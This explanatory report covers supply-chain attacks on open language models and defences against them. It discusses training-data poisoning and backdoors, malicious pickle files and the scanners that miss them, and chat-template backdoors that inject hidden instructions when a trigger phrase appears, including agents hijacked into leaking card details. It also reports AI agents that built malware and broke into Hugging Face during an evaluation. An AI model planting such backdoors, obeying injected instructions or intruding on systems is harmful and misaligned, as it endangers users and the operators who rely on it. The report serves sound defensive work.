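Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and pays reviewers to read 10,000 chosen at random. On average the sample will contain 10,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.025 poisoned documents. The chance of finding at least one is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

To have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, the reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that is roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. This assumes they recognise a poisoned document when they see it.

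If the attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the documents, the same sample of 10,000 would contain about ten poisoned ones and almost certainly expose the attack. A clean sample of 10,000 lets the developer say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.03% of the dataset is poisoned. But in a dataset of 100 million documents, that could still leave almost 30,000 poisoned ones, about 120 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

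Finding one poisoned document isn't enough unless it leads the developer to the others. To cut the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 100, the number at which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' tests, reviewers picking documents at random would have to read about 60% of the dataset.

Spot checks work much better on small datasets. If 250 of the firm's 50,000 conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time.

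### Filtering examples before fine-tuning

Software can check every example instead of a sample. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that uses each example's gradient, the set of changes to a model's weights that would make it more likely to give that example's answer. They argue that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. The model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, they say, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

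The filter works as follows:

1. It runs an example through the model and computes the gradient for the output layer, the last set of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. To save time, it keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.
2. It splits this table of numbers into separate directions, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each direction has a singular value, which measures its strength. The filter keeps the 16 largest.
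3. It divides each singular value by their total, giving shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, and computes the normalised entropy:

   H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If four directions shared the strength equally, H would be log 4 / log 16 = 0.5. After scoring every example, the method looks for two clear humps in the distribution of scores and sets a threshold at the low point between them. If there aren't two clear humps, it uses a threshold of 0.7. It then discards every example that scores above the threshold.

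Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. They poisoned 10% of each dataset. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between about 50% and 99.5% of the time. With the filter, no attack succeeded in any of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and every poisoned example was caught. The filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so checking the firm's 50,000 conversations would take about 17 to 42 minutes if they were of similar length.

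The number of clean examples lost depended on the dataset. In the best cases, the filter discarded one clean example along with 500 poisoned ones. In the worst case, on WebQA, a dataset of web questions, it discarded about 295 clean examples along with 340 poisoned ones. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on datasets with no poison, which is probably the usual situation for a firm. The false positive rate was 10.6% on WebQA and below 1% on the other three.

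An older filter, GraCeFul, groups examples with similar gradients and treats one group as poisoned. On WebQA it removed fewer clean examples than GradSentry but missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned ones. The backdoor still failed, so catching every poisoned example may not have been necessary there. GraCeFul did much worse when most of the data was poisoned, because the poisoned group was then the larger one. GradSentry scores each example separately and caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%.

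In all these tests, the backdoor added a fixed malicious link to the end of the answer. Such a link is conspicuous, so the results don't show how well the filter would catch poisoned examples whose answers look normal.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Zhao and colleagues also tried to beat their own filter. They padded the poisoned questions with ordinary text and put more of the correct answer before the malicious link to make the gradients look normal. The filter still caught every poisoned example. They attribute this to the link, which they say dominates the gradient regardless of the surrounding text.

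A more determined attacker could search for poisoned examples that score low on the filter's measure but still plant the backdoor. This would be difficult because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps as an image can, and weakening the gradient doesn't change its entropy. Zhao and colleagues did not test such an attack and don't claim the filter would stop it. They tested the filter only on fine-tuning data, so it may not work for pretraining.

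Filters that look for unusual text have done badly at catching poisoned examples that read like normal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language model used as a judge. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. The NSA recommends anomaly detection before training, but these results suggest that a firm shouldn't assume its data is free of poison because a detector finds none.

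Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, went further and gave defenders information they wouldn't have in practice. Their poisoned examples gave models a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, without openly mentioning it. They tested 11 defences, including a control that removed examples at random. In one test, they told a language model the subject and exactly how the attack worked, and had it remove any examples it found suspicious. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. No defence consistently stopped the attack, and a version with a trigger survived too. Most of these experiments poisoned the whole dataset, so the results are more relevant to buying a dataset from a dishonest supplier than to poisoning by a few dishonest customers.

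Draganov and colleagues also found that their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. The NSA also recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison, which should weaken an attack like theirs. It would have done little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, which worked about equally well however much clean data surrounded them. A firm doesn't know which kind of attack it faces, so it can't rely on adding clean data. Further training on clean data after the poisoning did slowly weaken one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but this repairs the model rather than protecting its data.

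These checks don't let the firm inspect the data used to train the model it downloaded. The NSA says that the developer should certify that this data contained no known compromised material and, ideally, provide test results for its filters. It also calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". Even an honest certificate covers only the poisoned data that the developer recognised.

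## Malicious code in model files: safe formats, restricted loaders and scanners

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, is the most common model format that can run code as it loads. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, adopted pickle in 2018. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) credits that decision with making pickle the industry standard.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about untrusted pickles back to 2011. Since then, researchers have found pickled models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The firm can avoid pickle, limit what a pickle may do while it loads, or scan the file beforehand.

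### How pickle runs code

Pickle saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. To load the object, Python follows the instructions in order, using a stack of values. Each instruction adds values to the top of the stack or takes them off.

Suppose a developer saves a small dictionary recording that a model has 32 layers. Apart from some bookkeeping, the pickle contains these instructions:

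| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports OrderedDict, a standard type of dictionary | OrderedDict |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | OrderedDict, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls OrderedDict with those arguments | An empty dictionary |
| BINUNICODE | Adds the text "layers" | The dictionary, "layers" |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 32 | The dictionary, "layers", 32 |
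| SETITEM | Stores 32 under "layers" | The dictionary, now with one entry |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | Nothing |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts pickle's risky instructions into those that import something, such as GLOBAL, those that call it, such as REDUCE, and those that alter an object, such as SETITEM. All three are harmless here because OrderedDict only makes a dictionary. But GLOBAL can import almost any function on the machine, and REDUCE will call it with whatever arguments the file supplies. If the file named a function that runs operating-system commands, Python would run the attacker's command at the third instruction. The remaining instructions could then rebuild a working model, so the user might notice nothing.

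Python can't block all imports and function calls when it loads a pickle file, because legitimate model files need them. A class can specify a function that rebuilds its objects, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. Machine-learning libraries use this feature to restore the parts of a network.

### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove the need for pickle. A safetensors file contains no instructions for the computer to run. It starts with 8 bytes that give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The tensors' values fill the rest of the file.

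Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the source code of the loader, includes a tiny example that holds a 2 × 2 table of whole numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the table takes 16. The header takes 60 bytes, and the whole file is 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes long. Before using any file, the loader checks that:

1. the header is at most 100 million bytes long, fits inside the file and is valid JSON, a standard text format;
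2. each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ends, with no gap or overlap;
3. each tensor's length matches its shape and number type, which here means 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes;
4. the last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

If the example had an 85th byte, the loader would reject it. An early version of the library lacked this check. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, found that a safetensors file would still load with extra data appended. An attacker could therefore build a file that was valid in two formats, and two programs could read it as two different models. The firm might then test a harmless model and serve a malicious one from the same file, and comparing hashes would not reveal the difference.

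The auditors also warned about headers that list the same tensor name twice. The official library rejects such files, but other parsers might accept them and differ in which entry they use. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation, still warns that some parsers may not reject duplicate names. The firm can avoid the problem by using the same parser to test and serve the model.

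Dahlgren and colleagues found no high-severity flaws, though only two consultants spent a week on the review. The library is small enough to inspect closely. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that some models use.

Safetensors has since become a PyTorch Foundation project, as reported in the foundation's *April, 2026* (2026) newsletter. Its maintainers want a safe format to be the default everywhere, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*.

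Safetensors can't store arbitrary Python objects, so some developers still use pickle for everything except the weights. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. If the firm's download includes such a file, the firm should delete it, since the model doesn't need those settings to answer customers. A safetensors model may also come with separate Python code, which the loader can run if a setting allows it. GGUF files hold data too, but they include a chat template, which is a small program.

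### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. In 2026, Qin and colleagues put the share at 9.3%, but they counted different repositories, so the two figures don't show how much pickle use changed.

The 2025 study covered 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of them dated from before safetensors was common. The 2026 study covered 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, all created between July 2025 and June 2026, so it excluded older models that were still popular.

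The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked that the files used pickle. That check ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so the age of the repositories probably explains more of the gap.

The lower figure suggests that most new models avoid pickle. Exceptions include files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Users downloaded the most popular exception 7.2 million times a month. A firm that relies on older models will come across pickle more often.

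### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader still runs the pickle's instructions but allows only certain imports and calls. The best known is PyTorch's weights-only mode, which has been the default since version 2.6.

According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the loader checks each name in the file against a fixed list instead of searching the machine for it. The list includes tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few standard containers. OrderedDict is on the list, so the example above would load. A file that named a function for running commands would fail at its first instruction. The loader also limits the kinds of object that some instructions may alter.

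This protection depends on the loader's code being secure, and researchers have found two serious flaws in it. In April 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credited Ji'an Zhou with showing that a malicious file could run code even in weights-only mode, which PyTorch's documentation had presented as safe. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

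Other software had relied on the broken protection. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had turned on weights-only mode to fix an earlier vulnerability. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* explains that this left users of older PyTorch versions vulnerable.

The other flaw became public in January 2026. According to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and might then run code. GitHub's advisory of the same title lists two causes. The loader let SETITEM, the instruction that stored the 32 in the example, act on objects that weren't dictionaries. It also didn't check, as the safetensors loader does, that the amount of data in the file matched the amount declared. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, and GCVE's record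 listed no known exploitation at the end of January.

Weights-only mode also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that weights-only mode could not load. Users can add functions to PyTorch's list of allowed functions, but have to judge for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries turn the protection off instead, including flair, a text-processing library whose models need functions that aren't on the list. Anyone who loads a flair model in the usual way is therefore not protected by the restricted loader, and may not realise it.

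### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which replaces PyTorch's single list of allowed functions with one for each type of model. It works out which functions a harmless file would need by analyzing the code that defines its parts in the library that made the model.

PickleBall starts with the class that represents the whole model. If a class names its own rebuilding function, it allows files to import and call that function. Otherwise, it allows files to import the class, then examines the class's variants and the types of its components in the same way. It stops when it finds no new classes.

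For example, a library's Model object might contain a Tensor object whose class specifies a function that reads the tensor's weights from disk. PickleBall would let a file import both Model and that function, but call only the function.

The tool then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. When a file refers to something outside the policy, PickleBall supplies an inert stand-in that raises an error only if it is used. Many models contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them, and the stand-ins let these models load.

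Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones:

| Loader | Benign models loaded | Malicious models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

PickleBall's advantage in this test was therefore convenience. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while weights-only mode loaded none. It loaded only 15 of 51 models in the YOLOv11 image-recognition family, largely because the files didn't use function names consistently. It also failed to load two speech models that weights-only mode could load.

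Working out a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library's code changes. Enforcing the policy increased loading time by an average of 2.62% compared with a version of pickle written entirely in Python. Most users have a faster version written in C, so they would probably see a larger percentage slowdown.

The perfect score on malicious models is encouraging, but earlier scanning studies had already found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, and all 84 called functions that no benign model needs. A more careful attacker might try to do harm using only permitted functions. PickleBall's policies can permit more functions than benign models use. For one popular text library, the policy allowed 61 functions, while the benign models called two. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that uses only permitted functions, but leave open whether one is possible.

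### Scanners and false alarms

A scanner examines a file before the user loads it and reports anything suspicious. Most scanners classify a pickle by the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan uses a denylist, so it flags functions known to be dangerous. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags everything not known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines the two.

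Only a few functions are dangerous in themselves, but Liu and colleagues found 133 functions in Python and its popular libraries that an attacker could use to reach them indirectly. Almost none of the 133 were on the scanners' denylists, so the scanners can miss such attacks. An allowlist avoids this problem, but it can reject harmless models, because nobody can list every function they use, especially as libraries keep changing.

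Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%). The 706 consisted of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that it had labelled unsafe, so they were not a random sample. All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models that used getattr, a standard Python function for fetching part of an object. Attackers can use getattr too, so a scanner that checks only the name can't distinguish the two uses.

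Hugging Face also labels some files "caution". In Qin and colleagues' survey, 2,998 of the 8,859 files with valid results had this label. Users who see warnings on about a third of files will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

### DITTO: looking at how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to take the context into account. It opens a file with the framework's own loader, then takes over just before the pickle's instructions run. It works through them without carrying out risky imports, calls or alterations, and for each one it records what the file would have called and with which arguments.

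A full record can contain thousands of steps, so DITTO keeps only those connected to functions that aren't on PyTorch's weights-only list. It then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like normal rebuilding or an attack. In one malicious file, it reduced 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing text to a function that runs it as Python code. For a YOLO model, the record would show getattr fetching part of the network, with no attempt to open files or connect to the internet.

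Qin and colleagues compared the scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The error rates count only the files that each scanner could scan, so PickleScan's 0% rate leaves out seven malicious examples that it couldn't scan.

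DITTO's lower false positive rate would save a lot of work. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in their survey of Hugging Face. If nearly all of them were benign and these rates held, PickleScan would raise about 2,700 false alarms and DITTO about 70.

DITTO's developers assembled the benchmark used to test it, and the results depend on which language model DITTO uses. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a much older and smaller model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were demonstrations that ran code without doing real damage, but a scanner should still flag them. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but one attempt is little evidence of how well it would resist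 a determined attacker.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

The pickle in a model file is often compressed or stored inside an archive. The framework can unpack the file, but most scanners use their own code to find the pickle, and that code may not check the same places. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five common frameworks can load a pickle. The scanners they tested completely missed 19 of them. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on every scanner.

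Liu and colleagues reported these weaknesses to the developers in 2025, but some remained the following year. When Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven of the unusual files, none of the three could scan any of them. DITTO handled all seven because it lets the framework unpack them. A firm that uses a scanner other than DITTO should reject any file the scanner cannot scan.

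Scanners can also misread a pickle they have found. A pickle can name a function directly or refer to it by a number in a table that Python keeps. An earlier instruction in the same file can change the table, so the function's name may never appear where a scanner expects it. Qin and colleagues made two examples of this. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing wrong, while Fickling failed because of a bug. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise one of the imports.

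Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, put the harmful code in a separate Python module, so the pickle only has to import it. In one variant, the harmful code replaces a module that scanners trust. That variant evaded 63% of the scanners they tried, because scanners check the name of an import without checking that the code behind it is genuine. The attacks also got past the checks on four model-sharing sites.

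Pradhan and colleagues report that this variant also evaded PyTorch's weights-only mode. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the DITTO paper, where Qin and colleagues write that nobody has discovered a way to exploit the functions on PyTorch's list. However, they were discussing attacks that chain permitted functions together, not ones that replace a function's code. If the attack works as described, a restricted loader is only as trustworthy as the Python installation around it. DITTO could be vulnerable too, because it discards steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's list.

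A scanner can avoid some of these problems by running the file in an isolated environment and watching what it does, because it then doesn't have to interpret the pickle itself. But it still has to recognise harmful behaviour. In Kellas and colleagues' tests, one such scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40 of the 84 malicious models. It monitored new programs, network connections and changes to file permissions, but not file reads or writes.

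### Loading a pickle safely

A firm may need an older model that its developer published only as a pickle file. If the developer signed the file, the firm should verify the signature first. It can then open the file with an up-to-date version of PyTorch in weights-only mode, on a machine with no passwords, customer records or internet connection. If the model loads, the firm can save the weights as safetensors, sign the new file and use only that copy.

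The isolated machine matters because converting a pickle usually means loading it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that safetensors' own tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code. If weights-only mode rejects the file, the firm could use a tool like PickleBall or have someone review the functions the file imports. Turning weights-only mode off because a scanner found nothing would be a poor substitute, since scanners have missed many malicious files.

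None of these steps examines what the model has learned, so a backdoor in the original model would survive the conversion. Kellas and colleagues exclude tampered weights from the threats PickleBall addresses, and the safetensors loader doesn't check whether the values are valid numbers. Finding a backdoor requires a different kind of scan that examines the weights or the model's behaviour.

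## Chat templates, settings and code shipped with the weights

An attacker can change how a model behaves without altering its weights. A language model responds to the exact text it receives, and the chat template supplies part of that text. Other files in the release can cause the loading software to run extra code.

Developers usually write chat templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. A GGUF file holds the template alongside the weights, while releases in other formats usually keep it in a separate file. In both cases, the software that serves the model runs the template before every reply.

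### How a message passes through the template

Suppose one of the firm's customers types "Where is my parcel? Please answer precisely." into the chat page. The message goes through these steps:

1. The firm's application checks the message for suspicious content and finds none.
2. The application places the message after the system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions to the model. It sends both to the inference engine, the program that runs the model.
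3. The engine runs the chat template, which marks who wrote each part and joins the parts into one text.
4. The tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, and the model answers.

A malicious template adds its own text at step 3, after the input check has finished. The chat page shows only the customer's message and the model's answer.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the attack formally. Write m for the conversation, T(m) for the text that the honest template produces, τ for a trigger phrase and π for the hidden instruction. The malicious template T′ produces

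T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ, and T(m) otherwise.

In the example, τ could be "please answer precisely" and π an instruction to give wrong answers. The hidden instruction comes before the firm's system prompt, where models learn to treat text as authoritative. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

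The attacker can download a model, replace its chat template and publish the result without access to the training data or the firm's servers. Few users would find a third-party copy odd, because developers often release only full-precision weights and leave volunteers to publish GGUF copies.

### Effects on answers

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 500 factual questions for each combination of template (honest or malicious) and trigger (present or absent). The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

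Combining the trigger with the malicious template reduced average accuracy from 89.6% to 14.8%. Either one alone changed accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model output "a doctor" instead of the correct answer, "a priest".

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. This worked about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a comment and 67% when it had to encode it. No model produced the link without both the trigger and the malicious template.

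The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. All four engines run the template that comes with the model, so switching engines gives the firm no protection.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on six open and three closed models. Its template adds the same instruction to every conversation, telling the model to give a certain label to any sentence that contains the trigger, so the model itself has to detect the trigger. The highest success rate across five datasets was 100%, but choosing a label is easier than writing a convincing false answer.

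The firm could expose the BadTemplate version by printing the full text that the model receives for any message. With the template that Fogel and colleagues used, the hidden instruction would appear in that text only if the message contained the trigger.

### Effects on agents

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so a hidden instruction can make it do harm directly. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two sets of agent tasks, in 3,868 runs. On the first set, AgentDojo, the triggered backdoor made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task in 68.9% of runs and Mistral-8B in 60.9%. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8% of runs.

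Qwen3-8B obeyed in only 19.2% of runs. The researchers don't count this as a safety feature, because in most of the runs where it didn't obey, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Models that followed instructions better tended to be easier to hijack, though the study doesn't show that one causes the other.

The second set, Agent Security Bench, comes with defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. These are the results for Mistral-8B:

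| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 78.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after each tool result | 82.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore other instructions | 36.2% |

The first two defences achieved little because they guard against text from outside, while the template inserts its instruction into the system prompt. The third more than halved the attack's success, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even on harmless inputs.

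Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on complete products. A shopping agent with a malicious template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials. It then finished the purchase normally, so the customer would have noticed nothing. It sent nothing in three other trials that never reached the checkout page.

### What the hub's scans detected

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with malicious templates to Hugging Face and report that its automated scans flagged none of them. Their only published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan. Wang and colleagues also found that the site's checks missed their attack. When they asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

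Hugging Face's scanners look for known malware and for pickles that run dangerous code. A malicious template contains only ordinary conditional statements and English sentences, so it matches neither. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Hugging Face could review chat templates centrally. In April 2026, the site held over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, few enough for staff to review by hand. After that, they would only need to review new ones.

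### Malicious models found in November 2026

Düzgün (2026) reports real attacks of this kind in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. By the next day, the five models had a total of 2,428 downloads.

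Three of the models used a trigger, as in the experiments by Fogel and colleagues. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark couldn't obtain a copy of the script, so its effect is unknown.

The other two files contained a Windows program, stored after the last tensor, that could spy on and control a computer. A GGUF file records where each tensor begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts and ignore anything left over, so both models worked normally. A safetensors loader would have rejected the extra bytes. The template made the model start each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program.

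The uploader published these two files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and changed the templates on 26 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report. A scan that checked only templates would have passed both files on 25 November. People who downloaded the files before the change have the hidden program on their disks, but no template that prompts them to start it.

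Düzgün's report says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although its headline describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims". One person or automated system can download a file several times. Downloading or loading these models did not by itself infect a computer. A user had to run the command, or an agent with the right permissions had to follow the false instruction. KIberblick says that the number of infected computers is unknown.

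By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found that Ollama, which also hosts models, still offered one of the files. That copy had the same hash as the malicious original and showed 173 downloads. Removing a repository does not delete copies that users have already saved.

Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it covers only what Malspark's tool could recognise in public repositories on one day. Ordinary virus scanning may also miss such files. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan, according to its documentation, covers only files under 2 GB, and a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters is about twice that size.

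### Settings that load outside code

A model's settings file usually names a network design that the loading library already includes. If the design is new, the settings can instead point to Python code, which the library downloads and runs. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to block this unless the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Once it is on, the downloaded code can do anything on the machine that the user can.

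ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that relied on this option, found by the security company JFrog. On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Its settings pointed to code that stole passwords and keys from the machine loading it. The release also contained two malicious pickle files and a template that tried to run code on the host.

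JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run stole the agent's own keys and posted them to Hugging Face, which let JFrog identify the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and triggered no warning on the site. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

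PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked the two pickles. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads language models, would have blocked the template because it runs templates in a sandbox that keeps them away from the operating system. Some other servers have no such sandbox. A sandbox doesn't help against the templates that Fogel and colleagues studied, because those attack the model without accessing the host.

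### Flaws in the trust_remote_code safeguard

Leaving trust_remote_code off should keep outside code from running, but researchers found several ways around it in 2026. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Users download the library about 7 million times a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for the flaws.

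Diffusers first downloaded a model's settings and checked them for any mention of custom code. It then downloaded the rest of the model, read the settings again and loaded any custom code they specified. An attacker could bypass the check by getting the second step to load code that the first had not detected.

In one flaw, the loading step would run a file with a particular name that the check ignored. In another, the attacker changed the repository between the two downloads, which were about 0.3 seconds apart. An attacker has many chances to hit that gap if the model is popular. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, at random moments, one brief change would catch 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035 of them on average, so an attacker would need about 29 attempts to catch one.

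Three related flaws affected users who took custom code from a second repository or loaded a model from their own disk. When loading from disk, Diffusers skipped the download step, which contained the check. GCVE (2026) confirms that the code ran even when the user had explicitly refused it. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code.

Hugging Face's Transformers library had similar problems. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), one field in a settings file could make versions before 5.3.0 fetch and run code from a repository the attacker controlled. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that this worked even against organisations that had turned off trust_remote_code, as Hugging Face advised. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw in version 5.2.0 that let a malicious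 repository bypass the same setting for one type of image-matching model.

Datasets can carry code too. In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset ran code on a company server through both its loading program and a template in its settings. The attackers then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

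The firm should therefore refuse remote code, keep its libraries up to date and still load new models on an isolated machine. ThreatRoundup also recommends blocking write access to Hugging Face from servers that load models, which would have kept the stolen keys in the JFrog case from leaving the machine. If the firm needs a model with custom code, someone has to read that code before loading the model.

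### Comparing the template with the original

A chat template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues suggest extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. An added condition and instruction would show up as extra lines, even if the attacker had disguised them.

The comparison also flags harmless changes. Companies often edit templates to add their own instructions, sometimes for safety. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, putting safety instructions in both the template and the system prompt raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, with no refusals of harmless ones. A hub that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms, but a firm checking one model can easily read a few changed lines. After approving a template, the firm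 can also supply that copy to llama.cpp or vLLM to use instead of the one in the file.

Hubs could instead scan for the typical structure of a backdoor, which is code that checks the user's message for specific words and, if it finds them, adds a system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that such a scanner would have flagged the poisoned files they tested, but that a careful attacker could disguise the structure. Comparison with a trusted original is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on recognising what the extra lines do.

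### Signing and pinning the whole release

A signature on a GGUF file covers the template inside it, but in other formats a signature on the weights alone leaves the template and settings unprotected.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* demonstrates an attack that uses only files shipped with the weights. These are the wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that the wrapper reads. The attacker puts a hidden marker in the wrapper and stores two values in the metadata: a hash of the wrapper, and a hash of the marker computed with a secret key. Each time the wrapper runs, it recomputes both hashes and changes the model's answer only if they match the stored ones.

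Someone who inspects only the metadata sees two values that look like ordinary checksums. The researchers ran the attack with 15 open and closed models. The weights never changed, so any signature on them would have stayed valid. However, the attack works only if the secret key is on the machine that runs the wrapper, so the attacker also needs some influence over how the victim sets up the software.

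Signing every file in the release stops the attack, provided the firm also insists on the original developer's signature.

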